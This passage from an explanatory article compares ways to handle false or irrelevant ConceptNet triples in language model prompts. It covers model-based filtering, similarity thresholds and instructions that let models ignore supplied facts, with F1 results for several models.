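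Filtering looks more promising for false triples. A capable model would probably give the goldfish myth a low score, and a program could check ConceptNet's everyday assertions once and store the results. But the model that does the filtering can detect errors only where it already has the correct information. It would remove the false triples that a strong model is least likely to be misled by, and might miss those on subjects it has little information about. Filtering would therefore help most if a large model cleaned the graph for a smaller one.

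### Relevance thresholds

In the earlier blanket example, a minimum similarity score of 0.6 would keep the facts about the closet and the bed and discard the one about warmth. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that being selective about ConceptNet facts helps an older model. One similar triple helped Llama 2 more than three did, and four lowered its accuracy to 56.4%, slightly below its score with no facts.

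Newer models like those in Canedo's tests have less to gain from a strict threshold, so it may do them more harm than good if it sometimes discards the needed fact. Irrelevant triples did slightly reduce the share of cited triples that matched one in the prompt, from 91.4% to 88.8%, which matters if users rely on those citations.

No threshold of this kind would remove the goldfish triple, because it is highly relevant to the question.

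### Telling the model it may ignore the facts

The easiest remedy is to change the instructions. In KAPING's tests, describing the facts as only possibly useful helped GPT-3 a good deal when retrieval missed the relevant facts, but hurt it slightly when retrieval found them. Canedo tested a more extreme case, giving six newer models all 50 triples from a different question. Canedo used two prompts, one with the instruction to answer "using only the provided facts" and one that allowed the models to add their own knowledge. The table shows the F1 scores.

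| Triples in the prompt | Only the provided facts | Facts and own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| For the right question | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| For a different question | 0.005 | 0.231 |

The prompts also asked for different answer formats, which affected the scoring, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable. The drop within each column is more reliable. With the freer prompt, the models still scored 0.551 on questions they could answer without a graph but only 0.006 on the rest, so permission to ignore the facts helps only if the model knows the answer.

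With the wrong triples, GPT-5 scored 0.387 while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.027, so Haiku was clearly much worse at ignoring the irrelevant facts. GPT-5 scored 0.334 with no triples, but those runs used yet another prompt, so its small rise with the wrong triples may not mean much.

Canedo attributes the near-zero score with the strict prompt to models declining to answer, which is not a hallucination. Restricting a model to the supplied facts can therefore work well when those facts are plainly off the topic. It is risky when they are on the topic but false, because following the instruction then means repeating the error.

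For everyday questions with ConceptNet, the freer instruction is probably better, since a current model is likely to answer correctly from its training and may detect a false triple. For obscure or private facts, the model's training provides little relevant information, so it is safer to restrict the model to the supplied facts and let it decline when they don't contain the answer.
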